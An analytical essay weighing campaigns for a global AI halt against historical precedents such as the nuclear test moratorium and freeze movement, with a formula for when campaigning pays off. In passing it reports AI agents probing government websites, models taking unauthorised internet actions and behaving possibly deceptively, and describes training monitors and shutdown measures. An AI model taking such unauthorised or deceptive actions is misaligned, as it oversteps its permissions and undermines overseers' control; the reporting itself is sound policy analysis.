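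The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, though they had signed no agreement to stop. They had rushed to test beforehand, setting off 116 explosions in 1958, compared with 55 in 1957. AI companies that saw a halt coming would have the same reason to rush.

In the summer of 1961, with tension rising over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume nuclear testing. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped to design the weapons, objected. The first test took place on 1 September, and by early November the Soviet Union had carried out 59. One was the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons, more than three times the size of the biggest American test. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test and in the atmosphere the following April.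 In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the highest number in any year.

The surge in nuclear tests after the moratorium looks much more like an overhang than anything in AI Impacts' graphs. Weapons designers had kept working while they could not test, so they had devices ready to try. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain together averaged about 62 tests a year from 1959 through 1962, slightly more than in 1957. By that measure, the moratorium postponed tests but prevented few. However, the number of tests doesn't measure how good the weapons were, and the Berlin crisis would have given both sides reason to test more anyway.

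The two biological moratoria ended when the people who imposed them were satisfied with a set of rules, while the nuclear one ended when one rival abandoned it and the other followed. A worldwide AI halt agreed between the United States and China could end either way, but if it lapsed before achieving its purpose, it would probably resemble the nuclear case. AI companies would then have one advantage that bomb designers lacked, because they could immediately use a larger stock of chips.

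Treaty negotiations continued after testing resumed. Negotiators had been unable to agree on how many inspections would be enough to detect secret underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both the American and Soviet governments, and radioactive fallout had become a public issue in many countries. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Fallout became less of a problem, but weapons development continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more underground tests after the treaty than it had conducted tests of all kinds before it.

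## What campaigns that missed their goal have gained

A campaign that fails to stop a technology can still slow its development or lead governments and companies to set up oversight that outlasts the campaign. Oversight is easier to find because it leaves behind laws, offices and inspectors, while researchers can only estimate how fast the technology would have advanced without the campaign.

### The nuclear freeze

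The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is the closest large precedent for a campaign to halt AI globally. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted its founding text in 1979 and 1980, calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to "immediately and jointly stop the nuclear arms race", as quoted in *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Both countries would freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. Peace groups had until then asked for a moratorium by the United States alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to a stop that bound both sides.

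Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982 and more than 2.3 million Americans signed petitions. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on a nuclear freeze approved it, and support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983. By comparison, the 2025 statement on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures worldwide.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Forsberg had wanted an immediate freeze, but the demand had softened by the time it reached Congress. The resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced left the two governments to decide when and how to achieve a freeze, as the National Academies recorded in 1985. Later in May the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile, so some members evidently saw no conflict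 between supporting a freeze and funding new weapons. The Republican Senate rejected a similar resolution, President Reagan won re-election in 1984, and the two countries never negotiated a freeze.

### What the freeze campaign changed

Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, thinks the nuclear freeze campaign achieved far more than its failure to win a freeze suggests. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution, he began telling audiences that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, recalled that the White House considered the campaign a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election in 1984. McFarlane led a group of officials from several agencies who toured the country speaking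 against the campaign.

There is good evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign affected what the Reagan administration said. The change came quickly, and the officials who felt the pressure have described it. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that the conservative organiser Terry Dolan, an opponent of the campaign, complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. Wittner considers the complaint exaggerated, since Reagan fought hard against the freeze and accused Soviet agents of starting the movement.

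The campaign may also have made negotiations start sooner. During the debate, The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* predicted that the campaign could force the White House into strategic arms talks much earlier than it wanted. Those talks opened in June 1982. The prediction is better evidence than most later recollections because it was made before the outcome was known. But Reagan had already said in November 1981 that he planned to begin such talks in 1982, so the campaign probably changed only their date.

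Historians disagree most about the treaties that followed, which abolished the two countries' medium-range missiles in 1987 and cut their long-range weapons in 1991. Wittner gives much of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met leaders of the freeze campaign and said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations into his thinking. His statement is useful evidence, though he also had reason to flatter the Western public.

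Conservatives instead credit Reagan's military build-up, including his planned missile shield and NATO's new missiles in Europe. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* describes this view but argues that popular movements were influential. If the conservatives are right, the cuts happened partly because the freeze failed. A freeze in 1982 would have kept NATO's new missiles out of Europe and left the Soviet ones in place, giving Moscow less reason to trade them away. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the reductions to support American military superiority. Officials with that aim might have sought similar treaties even without the protests.

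Randy Kehler, the freeze campaign's first coordinator, told ZNetwork that organisers never know what effect they will have, but that the campaign had made governments and the public more hostile to nuclear weapons than they would otherwise have been. This smaller claim fits the evidence better than Wittner's conclusion that the campaign secured its objectives. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time both countries had stopped testing, and its collapse is a major alternative explanation.

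The nuclear freeze campaign gained little time, because the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. Oversight improved more, but later. Inspectors from each country gained the right to visit the other's missile sites, and later agreements kept some form of inspection in place for decades. If the freeze campaign deserves even a small share of the credit, it achieved something substantial despite missing its goal.

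### What the signatories of 2023 hoped for

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the 2023 open letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

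They had other reasons for supporting the letter. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would help companies justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed rules "even if the moratorium failed".

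If those were the real aims, the letter could succeed without a pause. However, only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. By the time the students interviewed them, the letter was famous and no company had paused, so some signatories may have revised their memory of what they had wanted. The answers are also awkward for MIRI's case for candour, since people who signed a request they considered unrealistic or wrong were not saying plainly what they believed. Anyone who counted every signature as support for a pause would have overestimated that support.

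Reiner also thought companies had slowed down a little because of the letter, though he admitted nobody could know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that people with a chance of building the first human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in their way.

### After the letter

Six months later, Axios judged in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer campaign. Voters were telling pollsters that they feared AI. The White House had obtained safety commitments from leading companies in July, and the British government was about to hold a summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, called the commitments "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for more from the summit and from American legislation in 2024, but Congress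 passed no such law that year.

The summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at about the same time. Both developments followed the letter, but ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, would have alarmed governments without it. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on large AI models that the government announced in March 2023, shortly before the letter appeared. China published draft rules for chatbots and similar products less than three weeks after the letter, too soon for the letter to have been the main cause.

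ChatGPT alone would probably have led to new rules, public money and meetings with chief executives. It is less clear that it would have led to a summit about extreme risks rather than about jobs, copyright or false information. Campaigners may have influenced that choice of subject, but a warning that didn't ask for a halt may have mattered more than the demand for a pause. On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Britain announced its summit about a week later.

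Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their credibility with AI developers by implying that only they cared about humanity. Several leading developers have since asked for a slowdown anyway, though they might have listened to campaigners sooner.

The bodies created in 2023 have survived and still test frontier models, though both governments dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI a few months later. The company commitments have lasted less well as a check, because companies largely report on themselves. OpenAI (2025), for example, published its own account of how well it was keeping the promises it made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

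One idea from that period eventually delayed some development. In 2023 a UK government paper on safety practices described how companies could set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the promised protections were missing. That December, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which contains such thresholds. In August 2026 it cited evidence that a coming model might cross one of them as a reason for slowing down. This is the most plausible way the events of 2023 gained time in 2026. But companies needed some way to decide when a stronger model was safe to use, so they might have written similar frameworks even if nobody had asked for a pause.

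### California's second attempt

California provides a clearer case of a failure that led to a law, although the failed bill, SB 1047, did not propose a halt. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier AI.

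Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

The failed bill, SB 1047, almost certainly helped bring about SB 53. Both had the same sponsor and subject, and the governor who vetoed SB 1047 asked for the expert advice that shaped SB 53. In none of the other cases is the link so direct. This supports the idea that asking a government for more than it will grant can lead to something smaller. But SB 1047 would have required safety plans, which a governor could reduce to reporting rules. A demand to stop development is harder to scale back, and nobody knows whether a defeated halt bill would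 lead to a useful smaller one.

California's SB 53 has had some effect on companies. OpenAI published a governance framework to show how its practices meet the law and the EU's code of practice. It covers risks including cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and manipulation. OpenAI notes some of its internal practices go further than the law requires, so the law may have changed what it publishes more than what it does. A legal duty still has value if a company later loses interest in its own policy. It is unclear whether SB 53 prompted any of the incident reports companies released in 2026.

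### The new safeguards of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies accepted restrictions that would have surprised most observers in 2023. In August, OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold after part of the work resumed. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, adds that the company was building a system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes if a model in training acted suspiciously. In late September OpenAI paused again, and then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

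OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptably low, before they continue a major training run.

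The outside evaluators that Anthropic promised to admit have begun work. In November Amodei wrote that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, a change from President Trump's dismissive response in September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that such evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops.

Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

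Members of Congress have gone further in some respects. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That last power comes closest to what campaigners want, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

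Diplomacy has produced less. The White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front*, published in December, that he gave no details. A hotline could prevent an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it does not slow AI development.

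### Separating the campaign from the incidents

Most of these measures came soon after security incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to signs that the company's coming Astra model might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as the reason the industry needs stronger standards.

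These explanations do not prove that campaigning was irrelevant, since a company has little reason to credit protesters. The timing is stronger evidence that the incidents led to the pauses. Campaigners asked for a pause for more than three years without getting one, while OpenAI paused twice within about three months of a serious break-in. The incidents were also getting worse as models improved, which would have given the company reason to act in any political climate.

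Public pressure may still have affected how OpenAI responded. The company could have quietly repaired its test systems and carried on. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman began discussing a joint pause with rivals after widely shared warnings from former researchers, several resignations and the security disclosures. ABC News links the September agreement among industry leaders to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave a dire warning. Employees who resign in protest are separate from the halt campaign, but campaigners may have made it easier for them to be heard. Nobody has interviewed the people who made these decisions about what influenced them, as Wittner interviewed McFarlane, so we can only guess how much the campaign contributed.

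Governments also delay AI for their own reasons. In June, before most of these events, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and sought to approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The administration, which had shown no sympathy for a halt, cited security.

Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI also had commercial reasons for a pause. 刘 reports that some readers wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. When Altman was discussing a pause in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

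### Looking for a slowdown

If the 2023 letter slowed AI development, the effect was too small to see. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and there is no obvious slowdown after the letter.

AI progress still showed no slowdown in the autumn of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, a gain of that size would take a little over four months, but GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than three.

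One new record is weak evidence about a trend, and developers had done much of the work on the November models before the industry changed its tone. Altman said in August that the pause would affect more distant releases. The index is also too coarse to show a short delay, because a one-month delay lowers the best score by only about 1.2 points, much less than the gap between one record and the next. A six-month delay would lower it by seven points, which Epoch AI should be able to see during 2027 if the companies have slowed down.

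Individual delays are easier to find. The August pause lasted two weeks for the work that has since resumed, and the September pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but a successor came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for something better. Rivals did not have to wait for OpenAI, which further limits the time the rest of the world gained.

Routine safeguards may delay OpenAI more than its pauses do. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. If that applied to a whole training run, a company with a fixed supply of chips could do only about 83% as much training. With compute growing fivefold a year, making up the difference would take about six weeks. The true delay is probably shorter, because only part of a training run needs this monitoring. It would also occur once rather than every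 year. Monitoring is still useful even if the time it gains is small, and it keeps working after a pause ends.

### When weak oversight does harm

Weak oversight could be worse than none if it convinced people that someone had dealt with the danger. Newsom made this argument in his veto message for SB 1047, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also concentrates on the largest models.

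The nuclear freeze campaign suggests how false assurance might weaken a movement. Once Reagan was talking about peace, negotiating with Moscow and promising a shield against missiles, people had reason to think the government was handling the problem. News coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983 and the movement shrank, although both arsenals were still growing. The Senate defeat and Reagan's re-election also discouraged campaigners, so his reassurances explain only part of the decline.

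Company safety documents carry a similar risk because their names can suggest more rigor than they have. A legislator who hears that a model has a safety case may assume it is like an airliner's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends borrowing methods from those industries and doing much of the risk assessment before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. OpenAI's proposal to require documents before training continues partly follows that advice.

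Amodei hopes that good practice at one company will spread to others through competition for staff and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this can happen but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If he is right, the whole industry could adopt those standards and appear to have solved the problem while still being unsafe.

So far, weak rules do not seem to have satisfied the people demanding stronger ones. Members of Congress began proposing much tougher laws when SB 53 was a year old. Oversight can also increase alarm. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during routine tests and had behaved in possibly deceptive ways. 刘 lists that report among the events that preceded OpenAI's first pause.

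The institute could cause that alarm because it answers to a government and was free to publish bad news about the companies it tests. The evaluators now inside Anthropic can see far more than an outside tester, but the company can end their access unless Congress makes it compulsory.

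## How the effects of failure change the case for campaigning

The case for giving time or money to the halt campaign depends on the small chance of a large benefit, the likelier effects of failure, and the good the same resources could do elsewhere. A short formula can combine these to show how much harm from failure a given chance of success would justify, though nobody has measured its inputs.

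### The break-even chance of success

Let *p* be the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of a successful global halt, and *G* the cut in the risk of catastrophe if the halt succeeds. *N* is the net effect of failure: positive if a failed campaign leaves the world safer, negative if it leaves the world more dangerous. *K* is the risk reduction that supporters give up by not spending their effort elsewhere. *G*, *N* and *K* are all in percentage points of catastrophe risk. Campaigning is worthwhile when

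*pG* + (1 − *p*)*N* > *K*

Here *pG* is the expected gain from success and (1 − *p*)*N* is the expected effect of failure. If *G* is larger than *N*, the campaign breaks even when *p* is (*K* − *N*) / (*G* − *N*). The formula assumes that a halt is practically impossible without the campaign. If one might happen anyway, the probability of failure is a little lower than 1 − *p*, so *N* should get slightly less weight.

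These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a successful halt would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If failure adds half a point of risk and the effort has no other good use (*N* = −0.5, *K* = 0), the chance of success, *p*, must exceed about 2.4% for the campaign to be worthwhile. If failure adds three points instead, *p* must exceed about 13%. If failure adds half a point but the effort has an alternative use worth half a point (*K* = 0.5), the required *p* doubles from the first case to about 4.9%.

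If *N* is greater than *K*, campaigning is justified even if *p* is zero. PauseAI comes close to claiming this when it argues that an organised public helps no matter what law results. Leicht's argument implies that *N* is well below zero. PauseAI and Leicht could agree on the odds of a halt and still disagree about whether to campaign for one.

Expecting catastrophe doesn't necessarily justify campaigning at a much lower *p*. When *K* is zero, the break-even point depends only on the ratio of *N* to *G*. Someone who thinks the present course is very dangerous might put *G* at 60 instead of 20, but if a failed campaign would also do three times as much harm, the break-even point doesn't change. MIRI's researchers can justify a campaign that is unlikely to succeed because they also think that the modest laws a failed campaign might spoil are worth very little. With *G* at 60 and *N* at −0.5,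 the break-even point is about 0.8%.

*K* differs from person to person. A volunteer who would otherwise do nothing about AI gives up almost no risk reduction by joining a march, while a lawyer who could be drafting an auditing law may give up a lot. Campaigning can therefore be a sensible use of the volunteer's time but a poor use of the lawyer's. Each should also count only what their own effort adds. If thousands of others will campaign anyway, most of the benefit and harm will happen whether or not one more person joins.

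### Four kinds of failure in one number

*N* is an average over the four ways to fail, and their odds depend on how strong the campaign is. A weak campaign will usually win nothing. A campaign strong enough to move Congress, but not Beijing, makes both a partial halt and a global one more likely. The table gives invented figures for both kinds of campaign.

| How the campaign ends | Effect on safety (points) | Share of failures, weak campaign | Share of failures, strong campaign |
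|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Weaker rules | +1 | 15% | 25% |
| Partial halt | −4 | 4% | 20% |
| Lapsed halt | −6 | 1% | 5% |

On these figures, *N* is about −0.5 for the weak campaign and −1.1 for the strong one. Suppose *G* is 20 and *K* is zero. If the weak campaign raises the chance of a global halt by 3 percentage points, it has a net benefit of about 0.14 points. If the strong campaign raises the chance by 5 percentage points, it has a net loss of about 0.05 points, even though it is more likely to succeed. It would have to raise the chance by more than 5.2 percentage points to do more good than harm. More support can therefore make a campaign less worthwhile until it is strong enough to have a real chance of achieving a global halt.

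The result depends heavily on the figure for a partial halt. The −4 assumes that enough work moves to sufficiently careless developers to outweigh the delay. If a partial halt made the world safer by 2 points, *N* for the strong campaign would be +0.1, and the effects of failure alone would justify the campaign. Critics and supporters who want to know why they disagree could start with that row of the table.

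*N* should also exclude anything that would have happened without the campaign, and a recent prediction suggests that this is a lot. In November, Leicht (2026) predicted in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the speed of progress would soon frighten American politicians into trying to slow AI down, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has a good method ready, he expects crude measures, such as shutting a laboratory or two or banning the release of new models. In March he had blamed the halt campaign for making a bad domestic halt more likely. If frightened officials would impose one anyway, the campaign is responsible for less of the damage, which moves *N* closer to zero. People who can design better measures would also have more useful work to do, which raises *K* for them.

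### Positions between a halt and business as usual

In January 2026 Amodei advised people worried about AI to seek limited rules while they learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. Companies can take precautions voluntarily, but a law also burdens people who doubt the danger, and he allowed some chance that the doubters are right. He also thought that overly prescriptive laws could require tests that don't improve safety, which would waste time and make safety legislation look silly. He preferred to begin with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because the information companies disclose would show how serious the danger is. He wrote that if truly strong evidence emerged, the rules should be proportionately strong.

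In the formula's terms, this advice trades most of *p* for a better *N*. It also assumes that supporters can move up to stronger demands in time. Amodei's own demands grew stronger quickly. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government legal authority to block the release of dangerous models, with penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue and rising with repeated violations. By September he wanted a slowdown, and in November he wanted a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI.

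No federal law does what Anthropic asked for in June. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison is awkward for his advice to wait for evidence, because a gradual strategy works only if lawmakers can act soon after the evidence arrives.

Holden Karnofsky took a different intermediate position in 2023. He wrote that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but he expected campaigning to produce something weaker, so he considered which weaker halts he would want. He imagined an American law, with broad public support, that would ban training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good even with weak enforcement, no progress on a treaty, and no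 limits on chips or algorithms. He hoped the law would show other countries how seriously America took the threat, and that enforcement and international agreement would follow.

Karnofsky thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn, was patchily enforced, and had no effect on hardware or algorithms. Both halts he imagined would be imperfectly enforced and would let chips accumulate. They differ mainly in how long they would last and how many people would support them. He held both views with low confidence, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

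Karnofsky's distinction is more useful than a general verdict on partial halts, because it gives campaigners something to check before they accept a compromise. President Biden's order on AI was later revoked, which shows the danger of relying on a president. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans chose a slowdown than a stop, so a halt passed today might not have the public support Karnofsky had in mind. Foreign governments might also see an American law as an opportunity to catch up rather than as a warning about AI.

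Leicht still calls a pause a blunder, but he now wants governments to prepare ways of slowing AI before they need them. He describes input limits, which restrict resources such as compute, safety gates, which developers must pass before going further, and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. He thinks a lasting system would use all three in sequence. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the general aim "capability restraint", an ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

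Preparing to slow AI development should provoke less opposition than stopping it. Much of that preparation would also be useful for a halt, though someone would still have to decide when to use it.

### "Maybe pause later"

The supporter of a halt who answered Leicht's March essay argued that transparency rules and audits are supposed to reveal whether an AI system is too dangerous, but that their advocates never say what should happen if it is. He considered this the central weakness of every milder plan. He called the "maybe pause later" position incoherent and thought that people worried about AI had already wasted three years on weak demands.

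Waiting for information before taking a costly step is often sensible, so it is too strong to call waiting incoherent. But it is fair to complain that nobody says when they would act. In January Amodei said that much stronger action would require more evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", but he didn't say how much. He also didn't name any finding that would trigger the stop he promised in November.

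In 2023, Karnofsky proposed that companies commit in advance to pausing under stated conditions. He expected this to attract people who disagree about how likely the danger is, because someone who thinks a dangerous model is decades away loses little by agreeing to stop if one appears. He said that agreeing on some conditions for a pause did not rule out others. He also saw a risk that governments would treat company policies as sufficient, and wanted regulation that went further.

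Events in the autumn of 2026 partly tested commitments like these. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A few weeks later, it announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to improve future models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next generation by at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work.

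A supporter of a halt could argue that "later" has now come and amounts to a six-week delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company therefore acted before an accident forced it to, but it decided for itself how much to do. A threshold is much more useful if it comes with an agreed response and someone outside the company who can insist on it.

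Whether waiting is wise depends on how *p* and *G* change over time. A campaign with *p* at 3%, *G* at 20, *N* at −0.5 and *K* at zero is worth about 0.12 points now. If a year of evidence doubled *p* to 6%, but more advanced AI limited what a halt could achieve and reduced *G* to 12, the campaign would be worth about 0.25 points, so waiting would be better. If *G* fell to 8 instead, the campaign would be worth only about 0.01 points. Anyone who argues for waiting should therefore be able to explain why political support will grow faster than the opportunity shrinks.

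### Making failure cheaper

Campaigners have some control over *N* because they choose what to ask for. For instance, they could ask for restrictions that start only when other states join. This would limit displacement but let one reluctant government block the whole treaty.

Protesters have applied the same idea to companies. In *stop ai march*, the writer Robin Sloan describes joining a march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's because he admired its demand that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same. If this campaign fails because one laboratory refuses, no laboratory will have paused and no work will have moved elsewhere. But each chief executive could sign without expecting to pause, believing that another would never sign, and the demand doesn't specify what counts as credible. Matching pledges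 might also create legal trouble because they would look much more like an agreement between competitors than do the public statements at issue in the antitrust suit that Stan reported.

Waiting for other countries also gives up whatever one country could achieve alone. AI Futures Project suggested in August that it might be better to begin with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement, partly because Chinese companies would then have less to copy. A law that took effect only after China agreed would forgo that benefit until then.

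Lifting a halt in stages would reduce the harm done when it ends. Karnofsky imagined a series of small increases in scale, each followed by another pause, which could go on for decades. Amodei's proposed speed limit would build shorter waits into ordinary development. Parekh (2026) says in *AI*, a newsletter essay that cites Reuters, that the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a company produced such a model every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the interval, and 60 to 90 days would be between a third and a half. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

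Each stage gives the industry another chance to argue for a bigger step, and the regulator has to win that argument every time.

Covering chips would limit the overhang that makes a broken halt dangerous, but it would also create more opponents. A reader of Karnofsky's post argued that a decade-long hardware halt would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, causing large job losses and a fall in the stock market, and that the public would not support it. Another replied that the damage depended on the details, and that requiring chips with built-in monitoring might help today's manufacturers keep their lead. Limiting how companies use their chips would be less disruptive than limiting how many exist, but Leicht thinks limits on use are easy to game. For example, a company might describe research as customer service.

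Suppose the strong campaign in the table would raise the chance of a global halt by 6 points, and covering chips would reduce the harm of a lapsed halt from 6 points to 2. By the formula, *N* would improve from −1.1 to −0.9, so covering chips would be worthwhile only if it lowered *p* by less than about 0.9 points. That is a narrow margin for a demand that would turn the chip industry against the campaign. The margin would be wider if a lapse were more likely than the table assumes.

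Campaigners can also ask for oversight bodies that outlast the halt. If one law creates a regulator and imposes a halt, it can let the regulator keep its staff and its power to block unsafe models after the halt ends. A failed halt would then leave the world with more protection than it had before. But legislators can create the regulator and drop the halt, which would satisfy many of the people who wanted something done. The regulator might also lose its expertise during a long halt, with no new frontier models to examine, and might be too slow when development resumed. Leicht doubts that regular reports can provide continuous oversight when so much could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027, and he thinks even evaluators inside a company may struggle to follow AI systems that rapidly build their successors.

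A government could have the power to stop AI development without using it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), a short summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei wants the American government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily. Someone can oppose a stop today, as he does, and still want the government to be able to order one. A campaign that won only this power would have failed by its own standard. The next campaign would have much less left to ask for, though a president who disliked the idea of a stop could refuse to use the power.

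Finally, campaigners could protect their credibility by saying what would count against their warnings. Even an honest forecast can fail to do this. In 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on roughly the course they were then following. The range described his uncertainty, but almost nothing that happened afterwards could have shown it to be wrong.

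Amodei's September warning that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year is easier to check. Evaluators could test on a closed network whether the best agents can seize and hold it. If the agents of September 2027 failed badly, the warning would have been premature, and people could learn this without waiting for a disaster.

Such tests are risky, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. They also can't show whether MIRI's main warning, about superhuman AI, is correct. MIRI could instead predict what weaker models will do before superhuman AI is built, but its opponents would quote any failed predictions for years.
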